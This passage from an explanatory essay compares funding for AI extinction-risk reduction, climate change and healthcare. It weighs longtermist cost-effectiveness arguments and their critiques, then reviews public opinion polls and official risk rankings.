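The first premise rules out giving less weight to lives just because they are far in the future. If we discounted them by even 1% a year, the whole future of a steady population would count for only as much as its next hundred years at full weight, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would then fail. The fourth premise is there because the effects of most actions fade. A new clinic probably makes less difference to the world with each century, whereas the extinction of a species is permanent.

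*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2013 calculation of the value of reducing extinction risk. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10,000 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. That reduction would be worth as much as preventing every death from lack of good healthcare for more than eleven years.

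Greaves and MacAskill also compare costs. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, so $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, that saves 100 lives. The same $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, at $4,000 per life. The table gives their estimates of how many lives $100 would save, for three guesses about the number of future people.

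| Use of $100 | 100 trillion future people | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The lowest guess assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years. The highest depends on a small chance that people, or conscious machines, will settle other planets. Every extinction risk in the table ranks above bed nets under the two higher guesses. Under the lowest, only AI does, and bed nets beat the search for asteroids by a factor of about 800.

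The table's pandemic figures also involve healthcare, since they assume that $250 billion spent on stronger healthcare systems would cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1% of its current level. To a longtermist, this spending could be worth far more than bed nets, though still 5,000 times less than AI safety.

### Objections to counting the far future

People who take a person-affecting view reject the second premise, because they don't count the absence of future people as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could ruin the future even if humanity survives. If a dictator used AI to rule forever, billions of people might still be born, and preventing the dictatorship would improve lives rather than add more of them.

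This argument supports prioritizing AI but not asteroids, and it fails on some person-affecting views. The people born under the dictatorship would be different individuals from those born in freedom, so on a strict version of the view, the dictatorship harms none of them. Greaves and MacAskill find the strict version implausible, partly because it would also weaken the case for acting on climate change. Most of the damage from warming will fall on people not yet born, and climate policy affects who they will be, since it changes when couples meet and have children. The strict version is therefore likely to move climate change down the list along with AI.

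Another objection is that nobody can predict the effects of their actions so far ahead. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have backed spreading Christianity by force and never thought of hastening the scientific revolution. They answer that we only need a reasonable belief that AI safety work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, even if we don't know what the far future will be like.

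That handles uncertainty about the future better than uncertainty about the effect of the work. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety spending achieves. The field's main funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, nearly twice the sum that was supposed to prevent 1% of catastrophes, and nobody can measure whether spending that sum has done so. But even with only 100 trillion future people, AI safety spending beats bed nets by a factor of 4,000, so Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of its effect would have to be at least 4,000 times too high to change the ranking.

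The sixth premise has troubling implications when probabilities are tiny. Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as many, but if you take it, the 1,000 people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. But they point out that rules that avoid such gambles also have strange results. At some point, such a rule must refuse a very slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes.

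They also doubt that the probabilities in the AI case are small enough to be a problem. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, when the risk of death is about one in a million. By their figures, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. This is a good answer for governments but a much weaker one for individuals, because someone who gives $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference.

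### Thorstad's three mistakes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as people alive today. He thinks longtermists have made three mistakes in their calculations, each of which leads them to overestimate the value of preventing extinction.

One mistake is to treat the total risk over all of history as if people today could reduce it. Humanity has to survive every century, not just this one. If the risk is 10% a century, the chance of lasting another 100 centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Removing this century's risk altogether improves that only to one in 34,000. Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point" is a reduction in the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to get the risk down to about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad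 gives 1.6, but this doesn't affect his point.) Many longtermists put the present risk at 15–20% a century, so the reduction Bostrom describes as very small would have to be enormous, and later generations would have to maintain it.

Thorstad also complains that longtermists ignore the other things that could kill everyone. Suppose pandemics are the only threat, with a 1% risk each century. Humanity can expect to last about 99 more centuries, and eliminating the risk would let it survive for the full million years (10,000 centuries) that a common model allows. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and eliminating pandemics raises that to about 4.3.

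Thorstad applies this to the $250 billion pandemic programme, which one published estimate said would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20% background risk, he puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000, or $35,000 to $100,000 if the programme reduces only this century's risk. The best global health programmes cost about $100 by his estimate. The pandemic programme still does well on some more hopeful assumptions, but it no longer has a huge advantage. People who warn that humanity is in great danger from many sides therefore weaken the longtermist case for removing any one danger.

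The third mistake is to estimate the number of future people from how many the Earth or the galaxy could support, as longtermists tend to do. Birth rates are falling in most countries, though the population is far below any such limit. Suppose that four billion people are born in the next generation, and that each generation is four-fifths the size of the one before. Then 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 billion people are still to be born. The demographic model that Thorstad cites gives 20 to 30 billion, compared with the 50,000 trillion in one of MacAskill's illustrations. The model makes the bold assumption that people will go on having too few children to replace themselves for many centuries, but Thorstad is right that the longtermist figures need an equally bold assumption in the other direction.

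Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the next century or so, it may learn to control its technology, and the risk may fall to almost nothing. At 0.1% a century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 centuries instead of four. Thorstad thinks much more of the longtermist case depends on this hope than its supporters admit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* describes disputes about facts rather than mistakes in moral mathematics. That seems a fair criticism of the title, but the calculations still depend on those facts.

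Thorstad's corrections take away AI's astronomical lead in the ranking, but they don't settle whether it is still ahead. If the risk is 20% in every century, preventing a catastrophe in this one gains about five centuries of human life on average, or 50 billion lives at 10 billion people a century. Greaves and MacAskill's cut of one in 100,000 for $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is only about twice as good as bed nets. That cut is a hundredth of a 0.1% risk from AI, but someone who puts the total risk at 20% probably thinks AI accounts for much more than 0.1%. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Toby Ord estimated, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the cost falls to $20 per life.

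### Counting only people alive today

We can also leave out future people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million living people in expectation. According to *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its four top-rated programmes save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. Saving 8 million people at those prices would cost $28 billion to $44 billion. If the AI effort costs less than that, it does more good per dollar than the health charities.

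| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Living people saved, on average | Most the AI effort could cost and still do better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 million | $280–440 billion |
| 0.1 | 8 million | $28–44 billion |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $2.8–4.4 billion |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $280–440 million |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $28–44 million |

AI safety's $1.85 billion for 2026 falls between the third and fourth rows. To match the health charities, that spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 15,000. This is easy to believe for someone who thinks the risk is 5%, but not for someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000, because the money would then have to remove about half of the risk.

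The credibility of a promised risk reduction matters at least as much as its size. Suppose a laboratory says its programme will cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but an official thinks only one such promise in 20 comes true and the rest achieve nothing. The expected cut is then 0.005 points, or 400,000 lives saved, and the programme is worth at most $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. If some safety research also helps companies build dangerous systems sooner, the official should lower the estimate further.

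On Greaves and MacAskill's own cautious estimate, their $1 billion saves 80,000 living people at $12,500 each, which is two to four times what the health charities spend to save a life. But if we replace their 0.1% risk with 5%, the median answer in one survey of AI researchers, the cost falls to $250 and AI ranks well ahead. So AI can rank first even if we give future people no value, but only on a fairly high estimate of the risk or of what the money can do.

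However, the health charities couldn't spend $28 billion at today's prices. That is about 65 times the $427 million that GiveWell directed in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The cheapest opportunities to save lives would soon run out, which favours AI in any comparison of very large budgets. But the health programmes mostly save small children. If a child gains 50 healthy years and the average person alive today has 40 left, the AI effort has to cost a fifth less to match the health programmes.

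### What a government would pay

Governments usually pay far more than $5,500 to save a life. American officials value each life saved at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a road or a pollution rule is worth its cost. They base this figure on how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this standard test to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

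Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider events that would kill at least five billion people, and propose a package of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to cut the chance of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one, so the package saves about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. The benefits come later than the costs, but discounting them at 7% a year for ten years still leaves $646 billion, well above the package's cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

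Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But they don't derive either figure from data. They imagine a great many worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They also start from Ord's guesses about the risks, which put the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at 1.85%, so a one-in-1,000 reduction would remove only about a twentieth of the risk.

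The package passes the American test but is a poor buy by GiveWell's standards. Cutting the chance of five billion deaths by 0.1 points saves an expected five million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even a cut of 0.5 points only lowers that to $16,000. A government responsible for its own citizens and a donor who can help anyone may therefore rank the same work differently, even if they agree about the risks.

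The AI work might do better than the package as a whole, because Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for it. Most of the rest goes to pandemics. The AI work would match the health charities if it alone cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points.

They also advise longtermists not to ask governments for more than this kind of test supports. A government that gave full weight to all possible future people would have to impose huge sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, and citizens would vote it out of office. They suggest that longtermists persuade their fellow citizens instead. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to benefit future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild after a catastrophe.

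### Jones's model of AI spending

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a similar question about AI alone in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit COVID-19, which killed around 0.3% of people. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and making AI safer. They then face a single risk of extinction, and if they survive it, they enjoy the rest of their lives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

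s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a year of consumption is worth $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones regards as low, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

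Jones's full calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, at most half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk to 0.75%. He finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if future generations count for nothing. In ten million simulations with different values, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was at least 1%, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

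These results look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, but he calculates that eliminating all the avoidable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The January 2025 draft seems to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If we count all ten years' costs, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, so on his central assumptions the best amount to spend would be nothing.

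Some spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile. Jones's central case assumes that spending achieves very little, with $1 billion reducing the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, roughly a ninetieth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume. With their figure, $1 billion would save about 3,300 Americans in expectation, worth $33 billion at $10 million each. The case for spending the first few billion dollars is therefore much stronger than the case for spending a sixth of the economy. In slides from August, Jones (2025) called it "straightforward" to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, though that too depends on what the money would achieve.

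### Justice and people in need now

All of these sums add up small benefits to many people, and some philosophers think that is the wrong way to decide whom to help. They would compare people's claims one at a time. A woman who is bleeding after childbirth will die without treatment, while a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI lowers each living person's chance of death by one in 1,000. Her claim is much stronger than any one living person's claim to that cut, however many people would benefit from it.

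Greaves and MacAskill reply that small benefits sometimes add up to a duty. During the Second World War, one more British soldier made almost no difference to the safety of any particular person at home, but many people would say that he ought to fight. They concede that this is unlike leaving known people to die when you could have saved them. But much of healthcare doesn't involve saving known people either. GiveWell's figures of $6 for a net and $5,500 for a life imply that about 900 nets save one child, and nobody learns which child. Each net lowers somebody's chance of death by about one in 900, almost the same as the cut in AI risk. Comparing claims one at a time favours the maternity ward over AI research, but it gives bed nets much less of an advantage.

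Thorstad mentions duties to repair past wrongs as a possible reason to give priority to people alive now. Suppose a rich country's emissions have helped to flood an island state. If the country owes the islanders compensation, it can't withhold the money because it has found a better use for it. This gives climate adaptation a claim to funding that doesn't depend on its cost per life saved. The same reasoning applies to healthcare only where the country that pays helped to cause the need. It could also apply to AI, since the companies that build it are exposing people to a risk they never agreed to.

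Greaves and MacAskill think such duties are usually outweighed when enough is at stake, although they allow that some may be absolute. A debt is plausibly outweighed if paying it would deprive humanity of its future, but paying for sea walls would not do that.

### Dividing resources among moral views

An official who can't decide between these views could average them, weighting each by its probability, as with any other uncertainty, but longtermism would then nearly always determine the result. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that longtermism is right and a 90% chance that only people alive today count. A dollar for AI is worth 4,000 times as much as a dollar for bed nets on the first view, and a third as much on the second. The average is 0.1 × 4,000 + 0.9 × ⅓, or about 400, so all the money goes to AI because of a view that the official thinks is probably wrong.

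The alternative is to divide the budget in proportion to the probability of each view and spend each share on whatever is best according to that view. Out of $1 billion, $900 million would go to bed nets and $100 million to AI. If the official also gave some weight to justice, part of the money could pay for sea walls. Coefficient Giving has long divided its money in a similar way, which it calls "worldview diversification". It gave $351 million to AI safety and related work in 2025, and GiveWell counted a further $100 million from it for health programmes.

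A convinced longtermist would object that the official is letting a huge number of future people die, in expectation, to save a much smaller number now. Someone who counts only people alive today may see the $100 million for AI as a waste. Dividing the money gives each of them part of what they want, which is much of its appeal to an official who is unsure. Diminishing returns are another reason to divide it.

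Deciding who should set the shares is harder. The 10% for longtermism was a guess, and a different official might have said 1% or 50%. The result also depends on how we count the views. If longtermists who fear extinction and longtermists who fear dictatorship each asked for a separate share, together they might get twice as much money, even though nobody had become more convinced of longtermism.

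Pooling money from the two views' shares can also achieve more by the standards of both than spending the shares separately. Disease surveillance in poor countries, for example, is valuable on both views. It might not be the top priority on either, but if each share covered half the cost, each could do more good per dollar than it would alone.

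## How do the public and official bodies rank them?

The public's ranking depends on the question pollsters ask. When asked to list likely causes of human extinction, Britons mention climate change far more often than AI. American voters put healthcare above both when asked what will decide their vote. But in a survey of what Americans fear, AI harming politics came third, well above climate change and medical bills.

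### What people think could end humanity

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults online between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They asked respondents to name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", typing their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Elsey and Moss estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. Only 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters.

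These percentages show which dangers come to mind, not how likely people think they are. Someone who thinks climate change will almost certainly kill everyone counts the same as someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible but had to give an answer.

The question format also matters. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked British people to choose up to three causes from a list. About 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted, while only 38% chose climate change. YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each, while Elsey and Moss's nearly always gave three. That should have made all of YouGov's figures lower, but AI's was higher. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but worry about sounding silly.

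Limiting people to three answers also makes the results harder to interpret, because each answer leaves less room for others. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto did not raise concerns about it. They were also much less likely to mention climate change, which may have left them with a free answer. Age had a small effect on climate answers. If 58% of one age group named climate change, the survey's statistical model would predict about 51% for otherwise similar people 20 years older.

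AI ranked well below climate change in both British polls. But both polls are at least two years old, and people have had plenty of reasons to change their minds about AI since then.

### Concern and fear

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American citizens, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 52% for climate change.

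Concern about AI has probably risen a lot, but some of the 27-point difference must come from the wording. It is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. Quinnipiac also ran its poll soon after warnings about rogue AI agents, so part of the increase may fade.

Naming a cause seems to make people more concerned about human extinction. In YouGov's poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of humanity in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, even though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons also fears extinction. A poll that covers only AI, as Quinnipiac's did, therefore can't show whether AI ranks above climate change.

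People who are concerned about AI worry about different dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves.

Chapman University asks Americans each year how much they fear many different things. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, AI made the top ten for the first time in the spring 2026 survey. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. High medical bills ranked 18th, and climate change ranked somewhat lower.

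Marketplace summarized Chapman's survey as showing that Americans fear AI more than climate change. That is true of AI's effects on politics and the economy, but fears of AI replacing workers and harming personal relationships both ranked below climate change. The survey splits AI into at least five fears, which gives it more chances to reach the top ten. The two highest-ranked AI fears have little to do with extinction.

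Marketplace correspondent David Brancaccio suggests that people who want to make the world better use the list of fears as a priority list. That seems a mistake, because a person may be terrified of another world war and have no idea how to prevent one, while a problem that frightens hardly anyone may be cheap to solve.

### Worry and votes

Healthcare ranks first when pollsters ask Americans about their everyday worries. In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 adults (Health Populi, 2026) about 16 domestic issues, and 61% said they worried "a great deal" about healthcare access and affordability, according to Fox Business' *Rising healthcare costs, insurance premiums now worry Americans*. The economy was ten points behind. The quality of the environment ranked in the middle, according to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026).

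American respondents in this poll mostly take "healthcare" to mean insurance and medical bills in their own country. Their answers don't show whether they would spend public money on clinics in poor countries, so a high rank for healthcare in American polls is weak evidence of public support for universal health coverage worldwide.

The best recent comparison of all three problems comes from polling before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. The economy came first with 84% and healthcare third with 68%, while AI had 44% and environment and climate policy had 41%. Pew's companion report, *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), covers a survey of 5,062 adults between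 28 September and 4 October, in which 69% were very concerned about the cost of healthcare and 50% about AI's role in the economy.

Gallup telephoned 1,057 registered voters between 1 and 19 October. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran were the top issues. Half called healthcare extremely important to their vote, the same share as for the economy, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Climate change came last of 11 issues, at 29%.

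Voters in both polls could call as many issues important as they liked. The percentages are much lower when voters have to choose. Rowland (2026), in *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, reports an early October survey in which 2,527 registered voters each picked three issues from a list of 21. Of these voters, 46% picked inflation and 28% picked healthcare.

Few people name any of the three problems when they aren't given a list to choose from. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Healthcare was named by 4%, the environment or climate change by 1%, and the advance of computers and technology by less than half a per cent. The most common answer, at 28%, was the government and poor leadership.

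| Question | Who answered | Healthcare | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction (Elsey and Moss, 2024) | British adults | – | 58% | 9% |
| Concerned that it could end humanity (YouGov, 2023) | US citizens | – | 52% | 46% |
| Very important to your vote (Pew, October 2026) | US registered voters | 68% | 41% | 44% |
| Extremely important to your vote (Gallup, October 2026) | US registered voters | 50% | 29% | – |
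| Most important problem, no list (Gallup, July 2026) | US adults | 4% | 1% | Under 0.5% |

In an exit poll by CBS News (2026), voters choosing their most important issue from a list picked the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

### Other countries

GlobeScan, a polling company, interviewed 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories in July and August 2023. Its *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* reports that 64% called climate change a very serious global challenge and 26% said the same of AI. A year later The Elders, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 76% considered climate change a significant threat, while 71% said the same of pandemics and 60% of AI.

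Differences in question wording may partly explain why AI appears to have nearly caught up in one year. Calling something "a significant threat" takes much less conviction than calling it "very serious", and the lower bar could have raised AI's figure more because many people are unsure about it. In The Elders' survey, 29% said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks.

A newer survey, by the British company Public First, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third included the development of AI, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. People mentioned lost jobs, misuse by criminals and AI "taking control". The three surveys each asked a different question, so we can't measure how fast AI has risen as a concern, though it would be surprising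 if it hadn't.

### Thinking a danger is likely without putting it first

Pollsters use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. An issue can have low salience even among people who think it is extremely dangerous.

The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

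If 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely and 25% think so without putting AI in their top two issues, only about 2% think it likely and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of the voters who expect extinction (2 ÷ 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). Rounding could shift both numbers a little, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Most voters who put AI in their top two must be worried about something other than extinction, such as their jobs.

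Saying they "don't care" is unfair to many of these people, though, because a voter who puts rent first, wages second and AI third would count as not caring. Some may also have said "likely" without believing it, since people who expected everyone to die would presumably talk about little else.

People are far more willing to call AI a priority when they don't have to give up another one. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. About 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which doesn't rank AI above other risks.

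*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares that poll with two groups at Harvard who were asked the same question. About 40% of 273 undergraduates agreed in 2024. Researchers surveyed the other group before and after a public event at the university. Such a survey can show whether an event changes attendees' views, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to resemble American voters. The groups also answered at different times, while AI was improving quickly, so we can't tell whether students are more sceptical than voters or whether everyone's opinion has changed.

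### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to directly compare extinction with other problems. Their paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted society to spend much more on it, but they saw it as one of several important issues.

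The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Participants' median answer was that the chance would have to be about 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority.

A longtermist would find that threshold absurd, and it looks high even if we count only people alive today. If lack of good healthcare keeps killing 8.6 million people a year, it will kill 860 million over a century. An 11% chance of losing all eight billion people now alive has the same expected death toll (860 million ÷ 8 billion), so on this crude count, preventing extinction should overtake healthcare when the risk of extinction reaches 11%.

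But the participants' answers could be rational. They may think that nobody knows how to prevent extinction, in which case money spent on hospitals would do more good even if the risk were 20%. They may also feel stronger duties to people who are sick now than to people who might die in a catastrophe later. The 30% figure combines these judgements, so we can't tell from it alone which matters most.

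Coleman and colleagues also gave participants reasons to reconsider how important preventing extinction is, but participants' judgements of its importance relative to other issues hardly changed. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, an earlier version of their paper, describes these judgements as "relatively fixed". Field's short warnings had just as little effect on AI researchers.

If most people's threshold is near 30%, raising their estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% wouldn't make them put extinction first, even if the new estimate were right. Campaigners might do better to show that particular precautions work, though we can't tell from Coleman and colleagues' findings whether that would succeed either.

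An earlier Rethink Priorities survey, cited by Elsey and Moss, gives reason to doubt the 5% figure. Americans in that survey gave a median of about 15% for the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100, though the most common answer was only about 1%. The chance of extinction from any cause can't be lower than the chance from AI alone, yet the median for AI alone was three times as high. The two surveys had different participants and questions, but a gap this large suggests that many people don't have a firm number in mind.

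A 2019 paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, seems to point the other way. In it, 183 Americans compared the importance of funding work against extinction with that of funding other areas of government, such as education, healthcare and social security. Their average rating was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant that work against extinction was much more important. The sample was small, though, and the participants had been answering questions about how bad extinction would be. Asking people how probable extinction would have to be for them to put it first is a harder test, because they have to say what they would trade.

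### Official rankings

Official bodies also disagree about the order, mainly because they measure different things. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders to rate the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. Extreme weather came first on the ten-year list, followed by biodiversity loss and critical changes to the Earth's systems. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came fifth. On the two-year list, extreme weather was fourth and AI was 30th.

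The Forum's ranking combines opinions about severity and leaves out neglectedness and solvability. Its categories also affect the comparison. Climate change affects several of the environmental entries, while misinformation and cyberattacks, both of which AI can make worse, have their own entries. Lack of healthcare has no entry of its own, though it overlaps with entries such as infectious disease and declining health.

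The research institute RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 in response to a law the US Congress had passed two years earlier. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers judged that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of human activity. RAND also surveyed the public about the same six dangers for a separate report, *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*.

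RAND's list includes climate change and AI, but only in their catastrophic forms. A heatwave that kills thousands is too small to qualify. Lack of healthcare isn't on the list because it harms people steadily, not through a single event that RAND could assess. An official who relied on this assessment alone could overlook millions of deaths a year.

National risk registers have a more practical purpose. The British government uses its *National Risk Register* to help people prepare for emergencies such as floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each one, then place it on a grid by likelihood and impact. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for deliberate attacks. A pandemic is in the highest band for impact.

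The register includes heatwaves but leaves climate change itself to a separate analysis of long-term, or "chronic", risks, which also covers AI. This division makes sense for a fire service, which has to prepare for next summer's heat but cannot control carbon dioxide levels. But the grid would mislead a finance minister who used it to decide which problems deserve the most money.

| Ranking | What it measures | Climate change | AI | Lack of healthcare |
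|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Expected severity over two and ten years | Near the top | 30th, then fifth | No separate entry |
| RAND's assessment | Risk of worldwide catastrophe | One of six | One of six | Absent |
| Britain's register | Likelihood and impact of emergencies within a few years | Through heatwaves and floods | In a separate analysis | Absent, except through emergencies such as pandemics |

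Legislators' staff pay more attention to voters than to any of these documents. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 93%, healthcare by 37%, and AI and data centres by 6%. The staff were right that prices would come first, but Pew's 44% for AI suggests that they may have underestimated how many voters were thinking about it at all.

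### Why danger and priority come apart

People tend to give priority to what they have felt themselves. Karlyn Bowman, a public opinion specialist whom Rowland quotes, says everyone feels rising prices, whereas government debt is abstract. Human extinction caused by AI is even more abstract. The Argument's pollsters think voters will see the danger as theoretical until it affects their own lives, and worry that this may take a crisis. They compare it with abortion. Polls showed ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but the full political damage to Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

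People react strongly where AI already affects their daily lives. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% like them for it. Residents can object to a data centre's size and electricity use without having an opinion on superintelligence.

Personal experience probably also explains the rise in worry about healthcare. A temporary subsidy for American health insurance expired at the end of 2025. Fox Business cites an estimate that recipients' average annual premium payments would rise from $888 to $1,904. In April 2026, 73% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the affordability of healthcare was a very big problem for the country, up from 67% in February 2025.

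But the whole increase came from Democrats and Democratic leaners, whose share rose from 73% to 85%. Among Republicans it went from 61% to 60%. Higher premiums must have affected many Republican families as well, so experience alone can't explain the increase. People also seem to judge a problem partly by which party is in power and which one talks about it.

Party matters even more for climate change, as Pew's figures from October show.

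| Very important to your vote | All registered voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| AI | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

Voters as a whole rank AI three points above climate change, but the two parties rank them in opposite order. Democratic voters put climate change 12 points above AI, while Republican voters put it 19 points below. Both groups face the same climate, so neither ranking is more than weak evidence of which problem is more dangerous.

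AI has not become a party issue to the same extent. In July 2026, 51% of American adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. These voters may be very worried about AI but have no reason to choose a candidate based on it, because neither candidate offers what they want. Polls about voting measure how useful an issue is for choosing between candidates, which can be quite different from how much people care about it.

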